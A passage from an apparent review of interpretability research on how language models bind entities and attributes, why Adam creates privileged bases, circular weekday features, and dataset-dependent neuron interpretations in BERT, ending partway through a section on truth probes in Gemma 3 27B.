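One number per entity isn't enough when a text gives several facts about each. Suppose a table was made in Australia and designed in Italy, and a brush was made in China and designed in France. "Second entity" picks out the brush but can't distinguish China from France. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, propose that models use two indices, one for the entity and one for the relation:

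| | Made in (relation 1) | Designed in (relation 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Table (entity 1) | Australia | Italy |
| Brush (entity 2) | China | France |

Each pair of indices is a cell, and the main texts had twelve, from three entities with four relations each. Dai and colleagues generated 1,000 short narratives in each of five subject areas and recorded the activations at the attributes, such as "China", in layer 15 of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They then used partial least squares regression to find a few directions that best predict the two indices.

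Two to five directions were enough to predict the indices almost perfectly. The prediction accounted for about 95% of the variation in the indices ($R^2 \approx 0.95$) across 13 different arrangements of entities and relations. When Dai and colleagues plotted the activations along the top two directions, the points formed a rough grid. The grid is partly a result of the method, which looks for directions that predict the indices, so the causal tests are more convincing.

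In one of these tests, the researchers moved the activation at an attribute across the plane, using 10,000 target points. The model's score for that attribute was highest inside its own cell and fell smoothly with distance from the centre. Some cells didn't appear in some subject areas, which they attributed mainly to reducing the grid to two dimensions. In a second test, they perturbed activations along the directions they had found. This sharply reduced the model's accuracy, while perturbations along random directions had little or no effect.

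Their third test changed one index at a time. The model saw the example "table to Australia" and had to give the matching answer for "brush". On their account, the model takes the relation index from "Australia" and the entity index from "brush", and uses them to find the cell that holds China. Changing the relation index on "Australia" from 1 to 2 should therefore change the answer to France. In all five subject areas, edits like this lowered the model's score for the original answer and raised it for the answer they predicted.

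The relation index follows the order in which the text first introduces the relations, so "relation 2" is the second relation introduced, even if a later description puts it in a different position. The researchers kept the description of the first entity intact and shuffled the facts about the others, so that a person's favourite city might come before the birthplace. Directions they learned from one version of the text still predicted the indices in the other, with an $R^2$ of about 0.8.

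Other results suggest that the grid may not record order alone. Attributes that belonged to relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", had similar representations in the subspace. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, by contrast, describes a geometry that depends on the order of the facts and not on what the words mean. Dai and colleagues also found that their directions could predict 1, 3, 9 and 27 nearly as well as 1, 2, 3 and 4, and they infer that the model encodes rank rather than a numerical value. This is weak evidence, because a handful of directions can fit almost any numbering when there are so few values.

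The grid's exact location also varies between subject areas. In a shorter version of the paper, Dai and colleagues report that directions learned in one subject area usually predicted the indices in another with an $R^2$ between 0.45 and 0.8. Adding a vector to shift the activations from one subject area to the other improved the predictions, which suggests that the grids have a similar shape but different locations. However, the researchers computed a separate shift for each cell, so the shift alone can reveal which cell an activation belongs to. They acknowledge that the shift may contain information about the indices, since it sometimes predicted them better on its own than the unshifted activations did. In a collection of real documents, the indices were easier to recover from texts that closely resembled the training texts.

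### Order and position independence

Feng and Steinhardt found that exchanging the positions of two names made almost no difference. This seems to contradict the view that binding vectors encode order of mention, since the exchange should matter if they do. Whether it actually contradicts that view depends on when the researchers made the exchange.

| Change | Researchers | Timing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
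| Filler words before the list | Dai and colleagues | Before the model reads the list | Each box keeps its ordering index |
| Exchange of two sentences | Prakash and colleagues | Before the model reads the story | Each drink gets the other index |
| Exchange of two names' apparent positions | Feng and Steinhardt | After the model has computed the activations | Almost no change in the answers |

If the names' activations recorded order, that record would have moved with them. Feng and Steinhardt say that they study how stored activations influence the answers, not how the model constructs them. They also identify the label of the $k$-th pair with the number $k$. A model can use order to assign labels and then match them without regard to position.

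Order is also a convenient source of labels for a model that reads from left to right. When the model reaches "Alice", it has not yet seen "France", so the activation there can't contain the country. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that the activation can contain an address that the model later associates with the country. The number of people mentioned so far is available at that point and gives each person a different address.

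The two accounts are therefore mostly compatible. Feng and Steinhardt are right that matching depends on whether two labels agree, but the labels are also related to the text. In these tasks, anyone who knows the order of mention can predict which label an item will get.

It is less clear whether the model uses "third" as a position in an order or only to match items that share the same label. Moving a box's vector two steps along the ordering direction selects the item two places further on, but this would happen in any model that stores its labels in order along a line and picks the closest match. A question such as "Which box came third?" would be a better test, because the model would have to use the position itself to answer. The questions in the experiments above are only about what a box contains, what a character believes, or which attribute goes with an entity.

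### What "third" tells an observer

Suppose a researcher has found the ordering direction and reads "third" from an activation, but hasn't seen the text. In the templates about people who sell or move things, Dai and colleagues drew the objects at random from 224 words. If the researcher knows only that the question concerns the third person, all 224 objects are equally likely to be the answer. Seeing the list would let them identify the one correct object. The index has a consistent meaning, because the rule for finding the item is the same in every passage, but the item depends on the passage.

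The researcher also has to know what the model is counting. In Prakash and colleagues' account, the model counts characters, objects and states separately, and the activation at "coffee" holds an index from each count. In the lists of boxes, mentioning an earlier box again doesn't give it a new number. In the grid, the relation index depends on which relation the text introduced first. A reading of "second" could therefore refer to a person, a cup, a drink or a type of fact.

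Finally, a model can encode the same index in different subspaces for different sets of stories. Prakash and colleagues repeated some of their experiments on BigToM, an existing set of stories about beliefs, and found preliminary evidence that Llama-3-70B-Instruct used the same mechanism there. However, the subspace that encoded "first state" or "second state" at the last token was significantly different from the one in their own stories. Feng and Steinhardt's labels did transfer between tasks, but those were labels on the words of the passage, in another model. Someone who learned to read the index at the last token in one set of stories would therefore look in the wrong subspace in the other.

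## The view that several signals share the work of binding

Most of the evidence for arbitrary labels and for order of mention comes from short passages, often with only two pairs. In a list of two, every pair is either first or last. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that order of mention controls the answer only near the two ends. In the middle of a list, models also use signals tied to particular words.

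### Three signals

A model reads the text "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and the question "What does Tim love?" Before it can answer, the activation at the question's last token must hold something that leads to "tea". Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish three possibilities for what this is.

In the positional mechanism, the activation holds the group's ordering index, which is four here, and the model looks up the fourth group. In the lexical mechanism, the activation holds the word from the question, "Tim", and the model looks for the item bound to Tim. In the reflexive mechanism, the activation holds a pointer to the answer itself, and the model follows that pointer to "tea".

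The last of these seems roundabout because attention only runs backwards. Suppose the question is "Who loves tea?" "Tim" comes before "tea", so the activation at "Tim" can't contain anything that a search for "tea" could match. But the activation at "tea" can hold a pointer to "Tim". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model fetches the pointer from the first "tea", passes it to the last token and follows it back to "Tim".

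### One patch with three predictions

Normally all three signals lead to the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. To separate them, the researchers wrote a second text, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", with the question "What does Ann love?" They copied the activation at the last token from the run on this text into the run on the first. The model's new answer depends on what the activation contained.

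| Signal in the copied activation | Its value | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Second group | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | Pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None that the model uses | | tea |

Once the model has retrieved its answer, the activation contains the word "pie", and copying it reveals nothing about how the model found it. The researchers therefore patched the last layer before retrieval, which they located separately for each model.

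They tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They used two of the tasks for all nine models, and all ten tasks for two of the models. In most tasks a group has three items, as in "John performed rock music on the piano", so a question can ask for the first, second or third item.

In Gemma-2-2B, with 20 groups, the positional signal determined the answer when it selected the first or last group. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. There, the model relied mainly on the reflexive signal when the question asked for the first item in a group, and on the lexical signal when it asked for the last. It used both for the item in between. We would expect this pattern because attention runs backward. The other models and tasks showed much the same pattern, although position had a stronger effect in the larger Qwen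 models.

Many answers in the middle of the list fitted none of the three predictions. They mostly clustered around the group that the positional signal selected, so the model evidently encoded position only approximately. Similarly, probes could easily distinguish the first and last groups from the rest, but the middle groups overlapped.

Longer lists also make longer texts, so text length could have been the cause. To check this, the researchers padded shorter lists until they were as long as the 20-group text. The results changed little, which suggests that the number of groups was the cause.

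Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger report in their conference slides, *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, that the models' accuracy still stayed above 98% as the number of groups in the list grew. In another experiment they patched in a positional signal that agreed with one of the other two signals, and Gemma-2-2B consistently gave the answer that the two matching signals indicated. An imprecise positional signal is enough when a second signal identifies which of the neighbouring groups is right.

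### A formula for the mixture

To predict the answers after a patch, Gur-Arieh and colleagues give each group $i$ a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals select. The first term is a Gaussian centred on $i_P$, whose width $\sigma$ varies with the place in the list. The other terms are single peaks, because $\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\}$ is 1 for the group $i_L$ and 0 for all others. The weights $w$ come from the data, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

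In the example about Ann, $i_P=2$, $i_L=1$ and $i_R=3$. Jam gets the top of the bell curve. Ale gets the lexical weight plus some of the curve's left side, and pie gets the reflexive weight plus some of the curve's right side. The weights and the width of the curve determine which of the three scores highest.

The researchers fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2B's answers in the task about musicians. They made 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of the three indices and held back part of the data for testing. They scored the similarity between the predicted and actual probabilities as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so identical distributions score 1. The ranges below cover questions about the first, second and third items.

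| Formula | Similarity to the model's answers |
|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| All three, with position as a single peak | 0.85 to 0.86 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 to 0.84 |
| Lexical and reflexive signals only | 0.67 to 0.68 |
| The same probability for every group | 0.44 to 0.57 |
| Position only, as a single peak | 0.42 to 0.46 |

The full formula scored 0.95 on average, compared with 0.50 for a uniform guess and 0.44 for position as a single peak, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the prevailing view. The comparison is a little harsh, since a single peak puts all its probability on one group and gets no credit for a near miss. Position does much better as a bell curve, though still clearly worse than the full formula. The older account therefore left out the other signals and wrongly assumed that position was exact.

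The formula also simplifies the model's behavior by just adding the terms, though it still fits well. In the model, the lexical signal is stronger when it selects a group close to the one the positional signal selects, and weaker when it selects a group close to the one the reflexive signal selects.

### Testing the reflexive pointer

The patched model might answer "pie" because the copied activation already contained the answer, rather than a pointer to it. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that its answer was a word missing from the first text, such as "cod". An activation that contained the answer would make the model say "cod", whereas a pointer to "cod" would have no target in the first text.

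The model didn't output "cod". It relied on the positional signal instead and, as usual, sometimes chose a nearby item. When the researchers patched one layer later, after retrieval, it did output "cod", so it can name something that the text never mentions. They got a matching result when they blocked attention from the last token to the item that the pointer selects.

The example also shows that the pointer must identify its target by something connected with the word, not by a place in the text. "Pie" belongs to the second group in one text and the third in the other, yet the pointer still leads to it. The pointers that Wattenberg and Viégas describe, by contrast, store a position.

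The lexical and reflexive signals also reach the last token by different routes. The model can take the lexical signal directly from the question, but it has to get the reflexive signal from the earlier text. For questions that depend on the reflexive signal, the researchers stopped the word in the question from attending to its earlier mention and to the token after that mention, and accuracy fell to 6%. For questions that depend on the lexical signal, they blocked that word from attending to any item in the list at any layer, and accuracy was still 90%.

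### Filler text

Real documents rarely consist of twenty parallel clauses in a row. The researchers therefore inserted sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups, up to 500 tokens at a time. In Gemma-2-2B, making the text ten times longer had little effect on the balance between the signals. With still more filler, the lexical signal weakened and the model relied slightly more on the positional signal, even though that signal became less exact.

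With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this combination may explain why models often miss facts in the middle of long texts. But they designed the filler to contain nothing to keep track of. An ordinary document would add competing names and objects, and the experiment doesn't show how those would affect the signals.

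### When bindings change

The pairs stay fixed in all of these texts. If a later sentence moves an object to another box, a model could update its stored bindings immediately, or keep them unchanged and work out the new pairing when asked a question.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave CodeLlama-13B texts that list the contents of seven boxes and then add, remove or move objects. Each text ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". They trained two kinds of probe on the model's final activation. Probes that predicted which box each object was in were right less than 30% of the time for the objects in the text, with chance at about 12%. Probes that predicted whether an object was in the box named in the unfinished sentence were right nearly 90% of the time, with chance at 50%.

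Tang and colleagues also probed the sentences that describe the changes, but found no running record of the affected boxes there. A box's earlier contents were not easiest to read in earlier layers, which suggests that the model does not work through the changes one layer at a time. The researchers conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts in parallel at the last token, after identifying the box in question. This part of the evidence is only suggestive, because linear probes can miss information that isn't encoded linearly.

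Their experiments on single operations are more convincing. When a sentence puts a new object into a box, the model encodes the object's place in the order in the same subspace that it uses for the original contents. When a sentence removes an object, the model leaves the old binding in place and adds a tag to the object's name in that sentence, which makes the object a less likely answer. A probe could read the removal at both the object's name and the box's number, but the object came back only when the researchers erased the tag at the name.

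A tag on the object doesn't record which box it came from. Tang and colleagues predicted that this would cause mistakes that existing tests would miss. For example, if the hat is in Box 3 and the text says "Remove the hat from Box 0", the hat should stay in Box 3. CodeLlama-13B left it out of Box 3 in 84% of such cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. Erasing the tag at the best single layer restored the object in 66% and 59% of these failures, respectively. The account correctly predicted new mistakes, which is some reason to trust it. But when the text removes an object and then puts it in another box, CodeLlama-13B wrongly left the object out 62% of the time, while Llama-3.1-70B almost never did, so the larger model must have some way to override the tag.

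Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied swaps. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then says to swap the items of Box S and Box R, and asks what Box R contains. Let the three original pairs have the labels 0, 1 and 2. Oh and Demberg propose that the model keeps these labels and redirects the search when it answers, using

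$$\rho(0)=1, \qquad \rho(1)=0, \qquad \rho(2)=2$$

Box R has the label 0, which $\rho$ turns into 1, and the object with the label 1 is the sock.

To test this, they used patches to trace how information flowed. Information about the sock went straight from its first mention to the answer, while information about the boxes went through the swap sentence and the question. If the model had rebuilt the whole scene after the swap, copying the activation at the end of the swap sentence should have changed the answers about every box, but it affected only the box in the question. Copying the activation at the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect for all three.

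Oh and Demberg also found that a small set of attention heads accounts for most of a model's performance. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 heads reached an accuracy of 0.89 by themselves, compared with 1.00 for the whole model and 0.34 for random sets of 38. Small sets of heads also recovered most of the performance of three other models.

It is less certain that these heads match labels, and the evidence is good in only one of the four models, Gemma-2-9B. When the researchers shifted the label in a head's query in that model, the head switched its strongest attention to the other pair in 47% of cases. Shifting the labels in the keys did this in 31% of cases. Shifting both did so in only 12%, close to the 6% for a random shift. This is expected if the head matches labels, because two shifts in the same direction should cancel. In Gemma-3-12B, however, the effects were small, and in the two Llama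 models the shifts did not cancel.

### A stored state or a late decision

Oh and Demberg regard their results as consistent with those of Tang and colleagues, and the two agree on the main point, since neither team finds that the model rewrites all its bindings when something changes. They differ on what happens at the end. Tang and colleagues describe facts being collected in parallel, while the swap circuit works in stages, with one group of heads determining where the next attends.

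The tasks probably explain much of this difference. "Remove the jar from Box 2" names the jar, so the model can mark it directly, whereas "Swap the items of Box S and Box R" names only boxes, so the model has to find out what they contain. Tang and colleagues also suspect that a model has less need to track each change when the objects are named. The main swap experiments use texts with a single relevant swap, so they don't test whether the model would apply several in the right order.

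Some information about the current state seems to build up before the question. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) replaced the activations near the end of an object-tracking history with those from another history. This shifted the tracked state, even though the model still had access to the original text. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that all the work happens at the last token, but it doesn't require a complete map of which object is where. Oh and Demberg also found some information about the swap before the question. The most plausible reading is that models store partial results as they process the text and select between them late.

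Deciding late can cause errors when a text gives the same variable a new value. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) reassigned a variable repeatedly and asked Qwen2.5-7B for its current value. Of 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable. In a separate test with dialogues about preferences, they trained a probe on the model's final layer. When the model wrongly gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 85%, so the model had the information but selected the wrong item.

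The mixture of signals suggests why this is hard. Every assignment names the same variable, so the variable's name matches the old values as well as the new one. Only order or recency can distinguish them. Guo and colleagues analyse a one-layer transformer in which the probabilities of copying the current value $v_c$ and an old value $v_o$ depend on their attention scores $s_c$ and $s_o$:

$$\log \frac{P(v_c)}{P(v_o)} = \frac{s_c - s_o}{T}$$

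where $T$ is a constant that sets how sharply attention favours the higher score. If the scores are equal, each value gets the same share of attention, and with four old values the current one gets only a fifth.

Experiments on larger networks are consistent with this view. In Qwen2.5-7B, Guo and colleagues replaced the attention keys of the old values with keys from a run in which the model had answered correctly. This closed about half the gap in score between the right and wrong answers. In the much smaller Pythia-160M, they repaired the key of the latest update, which corrected 93% of errors when the question came immediately afterwards, but only 9% when the rest of the dialogue, including another mention of the old value, came first.

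More capable models also fail when the updates are complex. On 40 questions about logs with 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly. Both got all 40 right when the text stated the current contents. Nobody has yet shown that these failures have the same internal cause.

### Short lists and long lists

The evidence supports the order-of-mention view fairly well for short lists. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* measures how the last activation changes when a question switches from one fact to another, and averages the change over many texts. Adding this average to a new text with four facts and different names made the model answer with the intended fact in 84% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma-3-4B and 36% in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding random vectors almost never produced the intended answer.

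The experiment also indicates that the models count facts rather than people. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. The activation was closer to the one for "second fact" in at least 96% of cases in all three models. However, averaging over texts with other names removes any signal tied to a particular name, so the results show that order can select a fact but not how much the model relies on order when a name is also available.

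In lists of up to eight facts, the vectors for later positions lie closer together. The closer a position was to its nearest neighbour, the less reliably an added vector could select it. This would explain the near misses in long lists. It also fits Dai and colleagues' experiment with seven boxes, in which their edits failed to reach only the fourth item, the middle one.

The arbitrary-label view's central claim about distance still holds, since crowding in the middle of a list resembles the confusion that Feng and Steinhardt produced by moving two labels close together. But their formula gives an attribute only a lexical component and a pair number. If a model can find "ale" by searching for "Ann", the activation at "ale" must also contain something about Ann.

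Feng and Steinhardt could easily have missed this in their own tests. When they copied "Italy" into Alice's passage, nothing there matched any trace of Carol that the word carried. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models fall back on position in this situation. When Feng and Steinhardt exchanged the labels of two pairs, each pair was at an end of the list, where position is strongest.

The lexical signal also differs from a label in that a signal for "Ann" refers to Ann wherever it occurs, and only the item bound to her changes. Binding in a long list therefore depends partly on arbitrary-looking positions and partly on ordinary word meanings.

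The number of pairs that separates a short list from a long one varies by model. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* measures how many pairs a model can handle before its recall falls halfway to chance. Across 29 open models with up to 12 billion parameters, this capacity ranged from 3 to at least 24 pairs. In the Pythia family, which Feng and Steinhardt also used, it stayed between 3 and 6 pairs across model sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

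## Does a single dimension or direction mean the same thing everywhere?

The ordering direction puts the boxes in a list in order, although "third" refers to a different box in each text. Binding is only one reason why an orderly arrangement of values can lack a global meaning, one that holds across all kinds of text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, includes this stability in its definition of a concept, which says we should be able to recognize a concept as the same information in different contexts. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model's directions meet that standard, and the architecture gives no reason to expect that individual coordinates will.

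### Rotating the residual stream

Let $h$ be the vector in the residual stream at some token. A layer reads it by multiplying it by a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, and writes to it by adding the output of another matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$. Now choose any rotation $R$. Its transpose $R^\top$ undoes it. Replace every $W_{\text{out}}$ with $R\,W_{\text{out}}$ and every $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}R^\top$. The stream now contains $Rh$ instead of $h$, but each layer reads

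$$(W_{\text{in}}R^\top)(Rh) = W_{\text{in}}h$$

which is what it read before. The model computes the same function with completely different coordinates.

For a case in two dimensions, suppose the first coordinate encodes how positive a film review is and the second how formal it is. A positive review has the vector $(5,0)$ and a formal one $(0,5)$. A layer that needs the sentiment reads with the vector $(1,0)$ and gets 5 for the first review and 0 for the second. Take the rotation

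$$R = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & -0.8\\ 0.8 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The reviews move to $(3,4)$ and $(-4,3)$, and the reading vector moves to $(0.6, 0.8)$. The layer still computes $0.6\times3 + 0.8\times4 = 5$ and $0.6\times(-4)+0.8\times3 = 0$. Sentiment has a direction in both versions, but it has its own coordinate only in the first.

Transformers normalize the vector before each read, which complicates the argument slightly. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which depends only on the vector's length and so doesn't change under rotation. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, but we can absorb those factors into the next matrix before rotating. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, and the effect of that step does depend on rotation. For example, $(5,0)$ can be rotated into $(3,4)$, but subtracting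 the mean turns them into $(2.5,-2.5)$ and $(-0.5,0.5)$, which have different lengths. However, this step singles out only the direction in which all coordinates are equal, and treats all axes alike.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, trained a model with 200 million parameters using a version of RMSNorm that has a single learned factor. It performed as well as with LayerNorm. They then rotated all its weights at random. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, rose only slightly, by much less than the difference between training runs with different random seeds.

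### Why training may favour some axes

The same researchers found that the axes were special all the same. Their measure was kurtosis, which for the coordinates $x_d$ of an activation with mean $\bar{x}$ is

$$K = \frac{\operatorname{mean}\big[(x_d-\bar{x})^4\big]}{\operatorname{mean}\big[(x_d-\bar{x})^2\big]^2}$$

If a model stores its features along random directions, the coordinates should look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The real activations had a kurtosis far above 3 because a few coordinates had extreme values. After a random rotation, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3. When some axes stand out like this, researchers say the model has a privileged basis.

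The likely cause is Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models. Adam scales the update to each weight by the typical size of that weight's gradient (the slope of the loss), so its first step depends on little more than the gradient's sign. For a gradient of $(5,0)$, that step points along $(1,0)$. If the problem is rotated as above, the gradient becomes $(3,4)$. A step that rotated with the problem would point along $(0.6,0.8)$, but Adam's step points along $(1,1)$. Plain gradient descent moves along the gradient, so its steps do rotate with the problem.

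Elhage and colleagues pointed to Adam only by ruling out other causes. Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model twice. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (the amount above 3) rose above 100. With stochastic gradient descent, it stayed near 0, although training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam is the cause, at least in a small model trained on children's stories.

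Adam also breaks a similar symmetry inside attention heads. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained two copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function but whose query and key weights differed by a rotation. Gradient descent kept the copies equivalent, but Adam made them diverge at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key weights differed by 56%.

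It is less clear whether models benefit from special axes. Elhage and colleagues trained models with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers, and these models performed as well as the original. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) had Adam compute its updates in rotated coordinates, which brought kurtosis close to 3 without reducing performance. But *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) found that Adam trained transformers less well after random rotations of the parameter space. It also found structured rotations that did no harm or even helped, so the effect seems to depend on what is rotated and how.

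High kurtosis shows that a few coordinates are much larger than the others, which could be true even if they encoded nothing about the text. A privileged basis makes it reasonable to check individual coordinates for meanings, but it doesn't show that they have any.

### Days of the week on a circle

Sometimes a value is meaningful only in combination with another. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle. If we number the days from Monday as 0, an idealized version puts day $\alpha$ at

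$$\big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big)$$

| Day | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

A value of 0.62 on the first axis could mean Tuesday or Sunday, because that axis orders the days by their distance from Monday in either direction. If we rotated the axes so that the first one pointed at Thursday, it would order the days by their distance from Thursday instead, and nothing about the circle makes one choice better than the other.

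The second axis gives every day a different value, because seven is odd, so in principle it could identify the day alone. But the days are out of calendar order on it, and Tuesday and Wednesday are only 0.19 apart. Neighbouring days on the circle are 0.87 apart, so using both axes tolerates much more noise.

Arithmetic on the circle needs both axes too. Moving forward by $\beta$ days is a rotation, and the new first coordinate is

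$$\cos\frac{2\pi(\alpha+\beta)}{7} = \cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\cos\frac{2\pi\beta}{7} - \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\sin\frac{2\pi\beta}{7}$$

Tuesday and Sunday are both at 0.62 on the first axis, and only the second axis separates them. Two days after Tuesday is Thursday, at −0.90 on the first axis, while two days after Sunday is Tuesday, at 0.62.

Engels and colleagues define such cases generally, calling a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude vary roughly independently, so they count as two features. On the circle, a first coordinate of 0.62 leaves only two possible values for the second, so the coordinates form a single two-dimensional feature.

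They also tested whether models calculate with the circle, using prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They then moved the activation at the day's name to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of that activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the entire activation. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 correctly, so having the circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

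Some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, but a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday does not seem to mean Monday night. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that it might, because "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday in Mistral 7B. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the circle changed the hour that the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours. The seven days therefore seem to be separate states with nothing meaningful between them.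 This may not hold for continuous concepts such as colour, which the paper did not test.

The position of the circle also depends on the text. In excerpts from web pages, activations for the same weekday were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart. When Gupta and colleagues put each of the seven days at the end of every excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven activations, the scatter fell to 0.23. The preceding words had moved all seven days together and left their arrangement mostly intact. Both coordinates therefore aren't enough to identify the day reliably unless we also know where the circle's centre is in that text. Similarly, only the differences between labels mattered for binding vectors.

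### One neuron and four datasets

The best-known evidence that an interpretation can depend on the dataset comes from BERT, an early transformer that Google trained to fill in missing words. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages chosen for question answering, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. They represented each sentence by BERT's final activation at a special token at the start of the sentence, and called each of the activation's 768 coordinates a "neuron".

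Researchers interpreted a neuron by looking at the sentences with the highest values on it. For neuron 221, the top Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences in the question-answering passages began with dates, as in "On 16 June 2006". The top sentences in the novels described people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Each source on its own would have suggested a different explanation of the neuron, and each explanation would have been simple and convincing.

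To find out how common this was, the researchers asked annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them how each set had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets with the highest values on a neuron and about as often, 82%, in those with the highest values along a random direction, but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets. Neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. By this test, BERT's axes are no easier to interpret than random directions, as we would expect from the rotation argument.

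Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by the shape of the space. Each source occupies its own region, and a simple linear classifier could identify the source of most sentences from their activations alone. Similar sentences also lie close together. The sentences that score highest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours with something in common, and each source has different sentences at its edge. The annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns. One found an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another found 0.92.

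They distinguish three ways in which the space could represent a concept such as mathematics:

- With a global direction, sentences about mathematics become more common as we move along it from any starting point.
- A dataset-level direction works in the same way, but only in the region that one dataset occupies.
- A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which they become more common.

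BERT does have some global directions. For each neuron, the researchers sorted the sentences from each source into five groups by their value on that neuron. They then counted how often each of 915 words common in all four sources occurred in each group, and recorded how often the count rose or fell steadily across the five groups. The chance rates below assume the groups are in random order.

| Sources in which the trend is steady | Share of neuron–word pairs | Expected by chance |
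|---|---|---|
| A given one | 22.7% to 29.6% | 1.7% |
| A given two | 7.4% to 10.9% | 0.03% |
| A given three | 3.0% to 4.2% | 0.0005% |
| All four | 1.9% | 0.000008% |

Agreement between sources is a fairer test than comparing 1.9% with 1.7%, the chance rate for a single source. In 1.6% of pairs, the word became more common in all four sources or less common in all four. If trends in different sources were unrelated, we would expect about 0.06% from their separate rates. Still, only about one in fourteen of the trends in a single source held in all four. The words with the most trends were quotation marks and common words such as "can" and "is", which suggests that these global directions have more to do with style and grammar than with subject matter.

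### Evidence from newer models

BERT is small and old, and its neurons may be unusually hard to interpret. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which raise the probability of one particular next word should avoid the illusion, because they do the same thing in any context, but that the illusion could return if such a neuron were most active in only one kind of text. These neurons are probably the exception. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers had GPT-4 explain GPT-2's neurons, the explanations closely matched the behaviour of more than 1,000 neurons but failed for the vast majority. The neurons in both cases are units inside a layer, not coordinates of the residual stream.

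The clearest recent evidence concerns directions. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a linear probe on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish true from false answers to yes/no questions. They read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No" and scored the probe by

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\big]$$

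where $\phi$ is the probe's reading for an answer to question $q_i$, $a_i^+$ is the true answer and $a_i^-$ the false one. A negative margin means that false answers look more "factual" than true ones.

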